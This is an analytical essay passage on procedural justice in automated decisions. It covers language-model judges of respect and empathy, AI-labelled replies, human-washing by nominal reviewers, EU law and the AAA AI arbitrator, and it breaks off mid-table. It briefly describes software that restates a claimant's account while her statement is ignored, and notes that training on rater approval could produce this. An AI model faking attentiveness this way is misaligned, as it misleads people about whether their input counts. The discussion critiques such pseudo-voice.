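Automatic transcription introduces new errors. In Rochester it worked well for routine stops, but in chaotic ones it repeated phrases, confused speakers and missed shifts in tone. It also captured officers more reliably than civilians, because the officer wears the microphone. This is a problem for measuring voice, which depends on what the civilian tried to say. Even Oakland's professional transcripts left out intonation. In *What body cameras reveal about respect and race policing*, Camp lists a 2021 follow-up on intonation.

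### Turning a questionnaire into prompts

Researchers can use a language-model judge, which scores text in place of a human rater, to try to assess whether an explanation makes sense. Counting phrases cannot establish this. In *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Binkyte (2025) turned the interpersonal and informational parts of Colquitt's questionnaire into prompts for language models that negotiate with one another. Binkyte treats fairness as a property of the models' messages and does not assume that the models feel respected.

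One prompt asks whether the other agent's tone was polite and appropriate. Another asks whether its rationale was honest and sufficient, which is harder to judge, because a false explanation can be clear and detailed. After an exchange, the receiving model fills in an evaluation card with:

- the message it received;
- a respect score from 1 to 5, with a comment and a quoted example;
- an explanation score from 1 to 5, with a comment and a suggestion for a better explanation.

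Binkyte combines the scores that agent i receives over T exchanges into a weighted sum:

Fᵢ = Σₜ (α × respectᵢₜ + β × explanationᵢₜ)

Both weights are 0.5 by default. A refusal letter that scored 1 for respect and 5 for explanation would get 3, the same as a letter that scored 3 on both, so a good explanation can fully offset an insult. The sum also grows with the number of exchanges, so an official with twenty exchanges rated 3 on both scores would total 60, while one with ten exchanges rated 5 on both would total 50. Dividing by the number of exchanges would solve this, but Binkyte's score for a whole organisation divides only by the number of agents.

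### Equal splits refused for their tone

To test the framework, Binkyte had one GPT-4 agent propose to another how to divide ten tokens. The second agent filled in the card and accepted or refused the offer. The proposer's tone was respectful or dismissive, and its justification was clear or vague. The proposer kept five, six or seven tokens for itself, and the task was either collaborative or competitive. Binkyte ran each of the 24 combinations five times, for 120 runs. The table combines the two kinds of task.

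| Proposal | Accepted at 5:5 | Accepted at 6:4 | Accepted at 7:3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful, clear justification | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Respectful, vague justification | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Dismissive, clear justification | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Dismissive, vague justification | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The receiver refused seven equal splits, all dismissive in tone. If tone had made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all seven falling in the dismissive half would be about 1 in 240. The three unequal splits it accepted were all respectful, well justified and part of a collaborative task.

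A clear justification did not make up for a dismissive tone, and the wording of one refused proposal suggests why. The sender justified the equal split by claiming the most complex and critical work for itself, which counted as a clear justification but also belittled the receiver's role. Because an explanation can itself be insulting, tone and explanation are hard to vary separately.

The two scores on the card also varied with the result. In the collaborative task, respectful proposals with a clear justification averaged 5.0 for explanation when the split was equal and 4.0 when it was unequal. With a vague justification, the averages were 2.4 and 1.0. Binkyte suggests that unequal splits call for stronger explanations, which is reasonable. But if a housing office used such a judge, its refusal letters might score lower than its approvals simply because they were refusals. The office could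 check for this by having the judge score pairs of letters that give equally full reasons for granting and refusing the same claim.

### Did tone matter, or did the instructions make it matter?

Binkyte's instructions required the receiver to assess how clear the justification was and how respectful the tone was, then decide based on perceived fairness. A model that then refuses a rude proposal may only be following instructions. The finding that explanations mattered more in the competitive task has the same problem, because the prompt for that task added that any gain had to be "properly justified".

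Binkyte also fitted decision trees, which predict a result through a series of yes-or-no questions, and they classified every decision correctly. But a rule that accepts every equal split and refuses everything else gets 110 of the 120 runs right without using tone or explanation. Binkyte fitted a separate tree for each kind of task and reports no test on new runs, so the trees could easily have memorised the few remaining exceptions. Some proposals also appear word for word in both tasks, so there were fewer than 120 different messages.

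*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied politeness without telling the receivers to look for it. Agents played Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify and vote out hidden enemies. The researchers rewrote one player's messages to be blunt or friendly, checked that the content was the same, and replayed the day from a saved point. A friendly version might add "let's stick together on this one" to a call for a vote. Across 2,890 replays, including controls, no style changed trust in the speaker by more than 0.01 points on a ten-point scale beyond the changes that occurred anyway, and no style detectably changed the votes. Replaying a day with the original wording changed 16 per cent of votes, so small differences between runs can easily be chance.

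The two studies don't contradict each other outright, because Li and colleagues used a different model and a different task, and a blunt message is much milder than a dismissive one. But their result makes it risky to assume that language models respond to tone without being instructed to.

No human rated Binkyte's exchanges, so the scores show only that GPT-4 could distinguish styles it had written on request. A housing office would need to know whether such scores match people's ratings.

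### How closely judges agree with people

Most direct comparisons concern empathy in conversations about personal or medical problems. Empathy and respect both involve listening to people and acknowledging what they say rather than dismissing it, although a benefits officer can treat a claimant respectfully without sharing her feelings.

Researchers often measure agreement with weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D / D₀

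Kappa is 1 − D/D₀, where D is the average squared distance between two raters' scores and D₀ is the value expected if one rater's scores were shuffled at random. If D is 0.8 and D₀ is 2, kappa is 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had three experts, a group of crowd workers and three language models rate 200 conversations on 21 qualities. Median agreement (kappa) was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The table shows results for five qualities from a set of 50 conversations in which a person tried to support a troubled partner.

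| Quality | Between experts | Model and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the partner to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The model appears to beat the experts on three of the five qualities, partly because the researchers compared it with the median of the experts' scores, which is steadier than any one expert's scores. It did best at recognising questions that invite someone to say more, the quality closest to voice. It did worst at recognising dismissal, which is probably the closest to disrespect. In one example, a supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treated the partner's trouble as something everyone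 goes through.

Scores that match experts' ratings can also differ from the ratings of the people treated. When people seeking support rated the replies themselves, the crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did on six of nine qualities, with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the support seekers may both simply have been generous.

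A language-model judge can rank systems well and still score them too generously. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four such judges with three psychiatrically trained experts on replies to 1,000 people seeking mental-health support. For empathy, the judges ranked the systems that wrote the replies much as the experts did, with consistency between 0.84 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But their empathy scores were 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts' on a five-point scale, and agreement on the scores themselves was only 0.29 to 0.50. The consistency figures are uncertain because they rest on nine systems per judge. For GPT-4o, the interval runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

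Subtracting the average inflation would reduce the judges' typical error on a single reply only from 1.06–1.18 points to 0.85–0.90. An office could use such a judge to compare two versions of System B over many claims, but not to decide whether a particular letter was acceptable.

Scores also depend on the judge. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 rate speeches that the two models had written to tell patients their diagnosis. The judges' scores correlated at less than 0.5, and GPT-4o rated its own speeches as more empathic than human raters did. The human raters found GPT-4o's speeches to African women less emotionally warm than those to European women, but neither judge's scores differed significantly between the two groups. The study used only four human raters, all from the research team, so it needs to be replicated. The result is still worrying,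 because unequal respect is one of the main things an office would want a judge to catch.

### Stock sympathy and other errors

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews research which found that language-model judges favour longer answers more than people do. Fake references and rich formatting also sway both language-model and human judges. A language-model judge could give a refusal letter a higher score for a third paragraph of explanation that only repeats the first two.

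Language models also give too much credit to polite-sounding words. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts agreed with a language model that "please" and "thank you" were polite, but thought it overrated hedges such as "maybe" and "I think". The model also took "we" as a sign of solidarity when the word referred to an institution, as it often does in letters from a housing office.

A language model judge that favors stock phrases may still pass a check against human ratings, because people like those phrases too. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters gave language models' formulaic replies to posts seeking support between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, and gave replies by people with a background in psychology 3.71. A single formulaic reply may well deserve its score, but a claimant who receives the same sentence of sympathy three times will probably find it less empathetic.

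Indirect rudeness causes the opposite error. The judge that Li and colleagues used to classify politeness reached a kappa of 0.88 on their own examples but only 0.59 on another team's. In the second set, it recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 indirect ones. The people who labelled that set knew what each speaker privately thought, so they could tell that "It was interesting" was a veiled criticism of a terrible performance, which can't be determined from the words alone.

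A judge's written comments also do not reliably explain its scores. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested two judges on pairs of responses with irrelevant labels attached. Both favoured responses labelled as new or as written by an expert, but their comments did not mention this influence. Comments on an evaluation card can still direct a human reviewer to a particular sentence, but they are not evidence of why the judge gave its score.

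### What a transcript can show

Many of these judges date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models' scores may match people's more closely, but even a better model cannot recover information that the text leaves out.

| Part of treatment | What a judge can find in the text | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | An invitation to speak, follow-up questions, a restatement | Whether the statement affected the decision |
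| Interpersonal fairness | Greetings, thanks, apologies, open insults | Tone of voice, sarcasm, veiled contempt |
| Informational fairness | Reasons, their clarity, details of the claim | Whether the reasons are true and the real ones |
| Appeal | Instructions and a deadline | Whether anyone will review the case properly |

The middle column mostly lists identifiable acts. Kumar and colleagues found that experts, too, agreed most on qualities with clear markers, such as questions and advice, and less on those that required guessing at intentions. An office would therefore do better to ask a judge whether a letter gives a reason specific to the claim than to ask for an overall respect score. It should check each item separately against human ratings, because average agreement can look acceptable even when one item has a kappa of 0.17.

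Like a human rater, the judge needs to see the whole exchange. An office might refuse a claim with the words "You have not provided evidence of your rent" when the claimant sent her tenancy agreement two weeks earlier. The message is clear and polite, and only a judge that sees the earlier messages could find that the office had ignored what she sent.

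## The difference between feeling heard and being heard

Suppose a claimant spends ten minutes explaining to System B why her rent has gone up. The software restates her account correctly, asks whether it has missed anything and thanks her. The office then deletes her statement, and the software decides her claim from the form alone. She never finds out. She gives the hearing full marks on a questionnaire, and so does a language-model judge that reads the transcript. Suppose too that her statement would not have changed the decision. The decision is correct and she is content, so it is not obvious what the office did wrong.

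### Why a contented claimant may still have a complaint

Someone who cares only about results and feelings can object to deleting every statement, because that would eventually cause mistakes, but has no grounds to object to what happened to this claimant. If she has a complaint of her own, it must rest on something other than results or feelings.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits without first giving him an oral hearing. The Court weighed his interest in the benefits and the risk of a mistake, including how much extra safeguards would likely reduce that risk, against the burden on the government. Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, objected that this calculation values a hearing only for preventing mistakes. In *Due Process in the Administrative State* (1985), he explored a "dignitary" theory,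 which holds that officials must also preserve people's standing as rational agents who take part in decisions about themselves.

Mashaw conceded that the sense that process matters apart from the result may be a delusion, because people easily present a wish to win as a demand for fairness. So he tried to derive values such as participation, equality and privacy from liberal political theory instead of basing this theory on feelings. Under such a theory, the claimant took part in a conversation but not in the decision.

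The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats responsiveness as part of fair procedure. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), he contrasts applying a rule to a person with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a crumbling house. A person has her own view of how the rule applies to her, and a hearing lets her present it. Waldron's requirements for a fair procedure include reasons that respond to the evidence and arguments. The office could not have given the claimant such reasons, because it had thrown her arguments away.

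Stephen Darwall's essay *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977) explains why treating someone courteously is not the same as hearing them. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or achievements. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, when deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. A judge can owe recognition respect to a defendant whose conduct she despises. It concerns how the decision-maker deliberates, which a transcript of the hearing does not record. Software may have no attitudes. We would then have to ask whether the people who designed and ran System B arranged for the claimant's account to be given weight in the decision.

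In *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel rejects the view that what the claimant never learns cannot hurt her. He argues that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, and not the other way round. If she learned of the deletion years later, she would think that the office had wronged her at the time. A sceptic can explain this reaction as a useful habit, since people who minded only the betrayals they discovered would be easy to exploit. But the sceptic must then accept that an office does no wrong to any claimant it deceives successfully and without material harm.

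The same dispute arises over explanations. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the main purpose of the right to an explanation in data-protection law is to let people contest automated decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, ask whether such an explanation must be faithful to how the system actually worked, or need only be plausible. A litigant given a plausible but unfaithful explanation could feel well informed while preparing to contest reasons the system never used. Metikoš and van Domselaar suggest that a relational theory, which treats litigants as social beings as well as rational agents, may best protect people's ability to contest decisions.

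### The argument from trust and compliance

Researchers have good reasons to study perceptions. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) argues that democratic government should respond to citizens' preferences about procedures, and that citizens who think a procedure is fair are more likely to regard the authority as legitimate and to comply with the law. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) adds that people may refuse to cooperate with an automated system that seems unfair, even if it makes more accurate and equitable decisions. Officials who expect this reaction may hold back a system that would have helped.

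An office that hears everyone but leaves people feeling unheard has a real problem. However, compliance is desirable only when the authority deserves it, and an office that aims at compliance has as much reason to improve how its hearings look as to improve the hearings themselves, and more reason if the appearance is easier to improve.

The democratic argument is stronger, but it depends on citizens knowing what they are approving. The claimant approved of a procedure in which someone would consider her statement. Her high rating does not show whether she would accept the procedure the office actually used.

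### Human review that hardly reviews

A July 2026 study shows how much a procedure's apparent fairness can differ from its substance. In two experiments, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 participants to evaluate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. As in the 2022 robot-court experiments, people thought the algorithm less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer removed this gap, even when the human's scrutiny was minimal.

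The researchers call the resulting danger "human-washing", in which an authority can use nominal human oversight to make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. If the housing office hired someone to review System A's 420 refusals, the work would take 70 minutes at ten seconds each, or 140 hours at twenty minutes each. If both reviews earned the same fairness rating, an office that only wanted the rating would choose the shorter one. The measure would give it a reason to add a reviewer but no reason to let that person examine the cases properly.

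Participants may have had good reason for their ratings, because even a brief review can stop an outrageous decision and give people someone to hold responsible. But a reviewer who spends ten seconds on a file can't find out that the software ignored a tenancy agreement. If ratings don't change with the depth of the review, an office can't use them to judge whether its reviewers would catch such an error.

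The reassurance was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. In September 2025, when the project had just over 4,800 observations, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues reported that the original gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Perhaps a human reviewer reassures people only if they expect human officials to treat them fairly, though this would not explain why political views also matter.

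Two members of the same team, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, had earlier found somewhat more sensitivity to the reviewer's role when they asked people about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. In one version, the algorithm's assessment only gave the human decision-maker extra information. In another, the human relied on it more often than not. People rated the version with high human involvement as fairest and full automation as least fair, but they did not much care whether a human did all the work or a machine did most of it.

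Human involvement does not always help. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 1,050 people medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or both. People rated the advice labelled as human 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than the AI's and 0.26 more than the joint advice, so adding a human to the AI label made almost no difference to perceived empathy. In the court experiments the human kept the final decision, whereas a doctor who uses AI to write advice may seem to have left part of the caring to the AI.

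Perceptions also respond to some aspects of substance. Henning and Langenbach gave 4,250 Germans stories about a refugee's request for a transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Each decision came with one of five levels of explanation:

- no reasons;
- a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations;
- the general criteria;
- the criteria and how they applied to this case;
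- the criteria and what would have had to be different for another result.

Decisions seemed fairer when they came with reasons specific to the case than when they came with abstract reasons or none. Specific reasons improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between the two. People can therefore tell a stock explanation from one that addresses the case, but they can't tell whether the stated reasons produced the decision. A language model could write a convincing case-specific explanation for a refusal it had no part in making.

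European law addresses nominal review directly. As Metikoš and van Domselaar note, the EU's data-protection right to an explanation covers only decisions that are solely automated, so an authority might hope to avoid it by adding a human signature. Under guidelines that data-protection authorities adopted in 2017, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An auditor would have to check this by looking at the reviewers' powers, their working time and how often they depart from the software's output, because asking claimants would not reveal it.

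### What happens when people learn that an AI replied

Experiments on AI replies to personal problems show that people care who is on the other side of a conversation. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to record a description of a complex situation they were dealing with. Another participant, or Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat, then wrote a reply of similar length. When participants returned to read the reply, the researchers told them that either a human or Bing Chat had written it, regardless of who actually had. This let the researchers separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label.

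In all, 456 people rated their replies. The main measure averaged six items, on whether the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. A Korean teaching page, cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reanalyses the open data and gives the sum of squares for each effect, a measure of how much of the variation in ratings the effect accounts for. With four groups of equal size,

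sum of squares = N × d² / 4

where N is the number of people and d is the difference in points. For the effect of the label on feeling heard, 55.8 = 455 × d² / 4, so d is about 0.7. The table applies this calculation to all four ratings, on seven-point scales. The results are approximate because the groups were not exactly equal.

| Rating | AI wrote the reply | Label said "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| I felt heard | +0.6 | −0.7 |
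| The reply captured what I said | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| The responder understood me | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| I felt connected to the responder | +0.7 | −1.0 |

The AI label lowered the feeling of being heard by about as much for AI replies as for human ones. An honestly labelled AI reply should therefore score about 0.1 points below an honestly labelled human reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* similarly reports that people in the study felt equally heard by either when the labels were accurate. The label cancelled the advantage of the AI's wording but did not leave people feeling unheard.

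Later studies mostly agree on how a reply's wording affects people, but agree less on the effect of its label. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people who read replies about verbal harassment felt more heard by language models (5.43) than by human experts (4.15) or other people (4.39). Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe a replication of the label effect in which AI wrote every reply. People found a reply more empathetic when it was labelled as human, and less empathetic the more they suspected that AI had edited it.

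Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found that the label had little effect on readers of relationship advice. In their first experiment, with 641 participants after exclusions, it had no significant effect on any of four ratings. However, they excluded 288 people who could not recall their instructions, so the label may not have been prominent enough. In a second experiment, with 500 participants, they repeated the label on every page. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 on a five-point scale, and of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. The participants were judging advice to somebody else, which may also have weakened the effect.

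Wenger and colleagues let people choose whether a human or an AI would reply to them, and labelled both truthfully. In three studies, participants chose the human 57, 58 and 62 per cent of the time. In the second study, however, the AI's replies made them feel more heard than the human replies did, by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale. In the third study, which used human replies selected for their quality, the difference fell to 0.21 points. Most of the situations were imaginary, but the results suggest that people can feel heard by something they know to be an AI.

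### Is the label effect a bias?

Festor and colleagues call the lower ratings for AI-labelled text a "negativity bias". The term suggests an error, because the same text should get the same rating. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) suggests instead that people judge the response and its source separately, so a change in their judgement of the source need not be a mistake.

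Yin and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether the AI label biases people's ratings. How accurately a reply captures what someone said does not depend on who wrote it, so if the label lowers accuracy ratings, that looks like bias. Connection is different, because the author determines whether there is somebody to feel connected to. The label lowered accuracy ratings by about 0.24 standard deviations and connection ratings by about 0.59. Some of the effect therefore looks like bias, but the larger part concerns questions to which the label is relevant. Similarly, Festor and colleagues' item on emotional empathy asked whether the author seemed to have experienced similar emotions or situations, and people have a good reason to answer that differently about a chatbot.

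Two other findings support this reading. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), people thought that messages labelled as AI-assisted revealed less about the sender's moral character. An apology, for example, is evidence of remorse partly because the sender chose the words. An argument, unlike sympathy, is equally good whoever makes it, and *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that people were just as persuaded when they were told a message came from an AI. If people simply discounted anything from an AI, they should have found its arguments less persuasive too.

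None of these replies decided anything, however, and a claimant wants more than sympathy from a hearing; she wants her account to affect the decision. Knowing that an AI received it doesn't tell her whether it will. Software that weighs her statement and can grant her claim because of it gives her more of what Waldron describes than an official who signs the refusal without reading the file. In the court experiments, people took the word "human" as a sign of a fair process even when the human did very little. So a label can correct a claimant's belief about who is listening and still mislead her about whether what she says can affect the decision.

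Some people will think that a hearing also requires a human listener, because only a human can recognise the person being heard as an equal. The experiments cannot refute this view, and the ratings of connection suggest why it appeals to people. But even if a human listener is necessary, the office would still have to show that this person listened.

### When nobody is listening

People can feel close to a partner who has not read anything they wrote. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students take turns answering increasingly personal questions with an online partner. The partner's answers came from a fixed set written in advance by other students or by a language model playing fictional students, but participants believed the exchange was live. In the first study, the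 researchers excluded only 6 of the 359 people they recruited for doubting the cover story.

The exchanges still created closeness. In the more emotional conversations, students who thought their partner was human felt closer after the AI's answers than after the human ones, apparently because the AI's answers contained more self-disclosure. Telling students that their partner was an AI reduced the closeness but did not eliminate it, and it led them to write shorter replies. Closeness is not the same as feeling heard, and the students were not asking for a decision. But neither kind of partner could respond to anything they said, so their ratings could not have measured listening. The shorter replies matter for an office too, because a claimant who puts less effort into a statement to a machine may leave out a fact that would have helped her.

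Employees deal with the same manager for years, so they have more chance to notice pseudo-voice. *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (2012), by Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel, found that employees who thought their managers had no intention of considering their views spoke up less, and that this went with more conflict among colleagues. The study was a survey, so it can't show which came first, and it captures only the pseudo-voice that employees have detected. A housing claimant has little chance of detecting it, because she may meet the office once, see one decision and never learn how it treated other people's statements.

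The danger in MacCoun's "double-edged sword" is that an authority can use research on fair treatment to pacify people cheaply, by giving them a chance to speak instead of a better result. His 2005 review accepts that people respond strongly to fair treatment, even when they lose. A council with too little money for housing benefit could therefore spend some on warmer hearings and receive fewer complaints about refusals it should not have made. A satisfaction survey would record the drop in anger as an improvement, when it would be a symptom of the problem. A popular procedure is not necessarily suspect, because people are often calmer after a fair hearing precisely because it was fair. But the ratings are the same whether the hearing was fair or only pacified people.

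Before language models, an official had to pay attention to a claimant's account to restate it well, so a good restatement was reasonable evidence that the official had listened. A language model can produce one in seconds, even if none of the account reaches the person or system making the decision. Training a model to give responses that raters like could lead to this behaviour without anyone intending to deceive.

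People do not seem to have adjusted to this. In the second study by Wenger and colleagues, participants rated the AI's effort in replying 0.78 points higher than the humans' on a five-point scale. The more effort they perceived, the more heard they felt, though the link was weaker for AI replies than for human ones. A claimant who receives three careful paragraphs about her rent will naturally assume that someone took care over her case. Asking her more questions about how she felt will not correct the mistake, because she doesn't have the facts that would reveal it. The office has to trace how her statement was used in the decision and check whether it could have changed the result.

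## Testing whether what a person says can change the decision

The office's records can show whether a claimant's statement was still on file when System B decided her claim. An experiment is needed to find out whether a statement containing a good reason could have changed the decision.

### Features that are either present or absent

Some parts of a fair procedure are either present or absent. An auditor can establish whether the office told the claimant that software would assess her claim, whether she could respond before the decision, whether she received reasons and could appeal, and whether the person hearing the appeal had the power to reverse the refusal.

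A procedure for hearing people can exist on paper and never change a decision, so records of its use are more informative than the written rules. Of the 420 claimants whom System B refused, 60 had valid claims, so if a random sample of the 420 appealed, about one appeal in seven should succeed. A reviewer who has upheld 300 refusals in a row may have the power to reverse decisions but is evidently not using it.

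The law already requires some of these features. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. Housing benefit decisions would probably fall under the exception for legal authorisation. The authorising law must then contain "suitable measures" to protect the claimant, but Article 22 does not specify them.

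The EU AI Act treats software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse it. Article 86 entitles a person affected by a decision to an explanation, from the organisation that used the system, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, this right also covers decisions in which a human took part, so having an official sign off on a decision would not remove the duty to explain it.

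The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended *Article 113* of the EU AI Act in July 2026, delaying the application of Article 14 to benefits software until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not on the list of postponed provisions, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. It is therefore unclear whether a claimant could rely on Article 86 today.

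New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that largely replaces or guides an employer's discretion in hiring and promotion. Before using the software, the employer must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process, but the city's rules don't require the employer to provide one. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it measures outcomes. The law doesn't require employers to give reasons or offer an appeal, although the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued an appeal more than twice as much as an audit.

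None of these provisions requires an organisation to show how often a person's statement changes the result.

### An AI arbitrator that restates each side's case

In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that need no live witnesses. Both sides must agree to use it. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a case proceeds as follows:

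1. The claimant files a claim and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process and respond.
2. Each side submits its arguments and evidence in turn.
3. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and both sides can comment on the summaries.
4. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. A human arbitrator, whom the AI selects from the association's roster, approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the award.
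6. For ten business days, either side can ask the arbitrator to correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator cannot reconsider anything else.

The third step closely resembles System B's restatement. The American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* describes the system as summarizing each party's case and asking, "Did I get it right?" The human arbitrator can see the parties' comments, so a builder who notices that the summary omits a delivery note can say so while it can still affect the decision.

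She has no such opportunity once the AI starts analyzing her case. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties see neither its analysis of the key issues nor the draft award. The builder might confirm that the AI has understood her argument about late delivery, then lose because it applied the wrong clause of the contract. She would discover the error from the final award, too late to contest it within the process. A court probably would not help either. The law professor David Horton says in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that American courts generally cannot examine arbitrators' reasoning.

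Ordinary arbitrators seldom show the parties a draft, and their awards are just as hard to overturn, so the AI process is no worse in these respects. It also lets the parties choose at the outset to make the award advisory. But a checklist entry of "chance to respond: yes" would not show that the parties can respond to the summary of the case but not to the reasoning about it.

### What the association claims and what anyone has measured

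| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Cases finish 20–25 per cent faster | Testing before the launch |
| Costs fall by at least 35 per cent | Testing before the launch |
| Parties feel heard when the AI restates their case | Earlier research on procedural justice, but no ratings from parties |
| A human arbitrator makes the decision | Rules that give the arbitrator full power to rewrite, but no figures on how often arbitrators do so |

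The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* first reported the savings, as results of "early testing", three weeks before the launch. The association has also told Bloomberg Government that the system can reduce a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a cut of 40 to 50 per cent, but has not explained why the figures differ.

Real cases came slowly. Simson (2026) reported in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* that lawyers were reluctant to be the first to try the system. The system had issued no awards by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association has since opened it to commercial disputes. Its product page now attributes the savings to "early results" but does not give the number of cases behind them.

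Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, said she thought parties would come to value the AI's restatements, citing the finding that people who feel heard accept unfavourable outcomes more readily. Her prediction is plausible, given how people rate AI replies to their personal problems. But a company that has lost a payment dispute may care less about an accurate summary than someone describing a crisis does.

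The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it more than those who don't. This doesn't fill this gap, because the survey covered AI in general, and people who already trusted AI were probably more likely to start using it.

The most useful missing figure is how often arbitrators change the AI's draft. In the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, a supporter of the project acknowledges the fear that arbitrators will rubber-stamp drafts, but prefers to believe they will be extra vigilant. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, is less confident, because people who review a machine's recommendations tend to accept them even when they contain errors. If arbitrators do this, the process would be human-washing, whatever powers the rules give them.

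The association could compare its drafts with the signed awards, but the comparison would be hard to interpret. If arbitrators leave 95 per cent of drafts unchanged, they may be inattentive, or the drafts may be good. Courts face a similar problem. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect this without an obvious sign such as an invented citation. One way to check whether arbitrators review drafts carefully is to give them practice cases in which some drafts contain a planted error and count how many errors they catch.

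### Changing one fact and deciding the case again

The office can also run a counterfactual test on the whole procedure by changing one thing in a case, running the case again and checking whether the decision changes. To test voice, it should change what the claimant says.

In this example with invented numbers, System B has refused 100 claims because each claimant's recorded income was slightly above the limit. A tester adds a statement to each claim, with evidence, that part of the income was a repaid loan, which the rules do not count. Every claim is now valid. The tester then returns to the original 100 claims and instead adds a fact that is irrelevant to eligibility, such as that the claimant went to school in the town. The first statement changes 60 of the 100 decisions and the second changes 15.

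System B responds to what people say, and much more to relevant facts than to irrelevant ones. However, it still refuses 40 people whose statements should have won their claims, and it reverses 15 decisions for no good reason. Some of those 15 reversals may be random, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The office should also run the original claims again with nothing added. If 12 decisions changed in that run, the remark about school would have had little effect, and the main fault would be instability.

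The table compares System B with three other invented systems.

| System | Decisions changed by a relevant fact | Decisions changed by an irrelevant fact | Difference |
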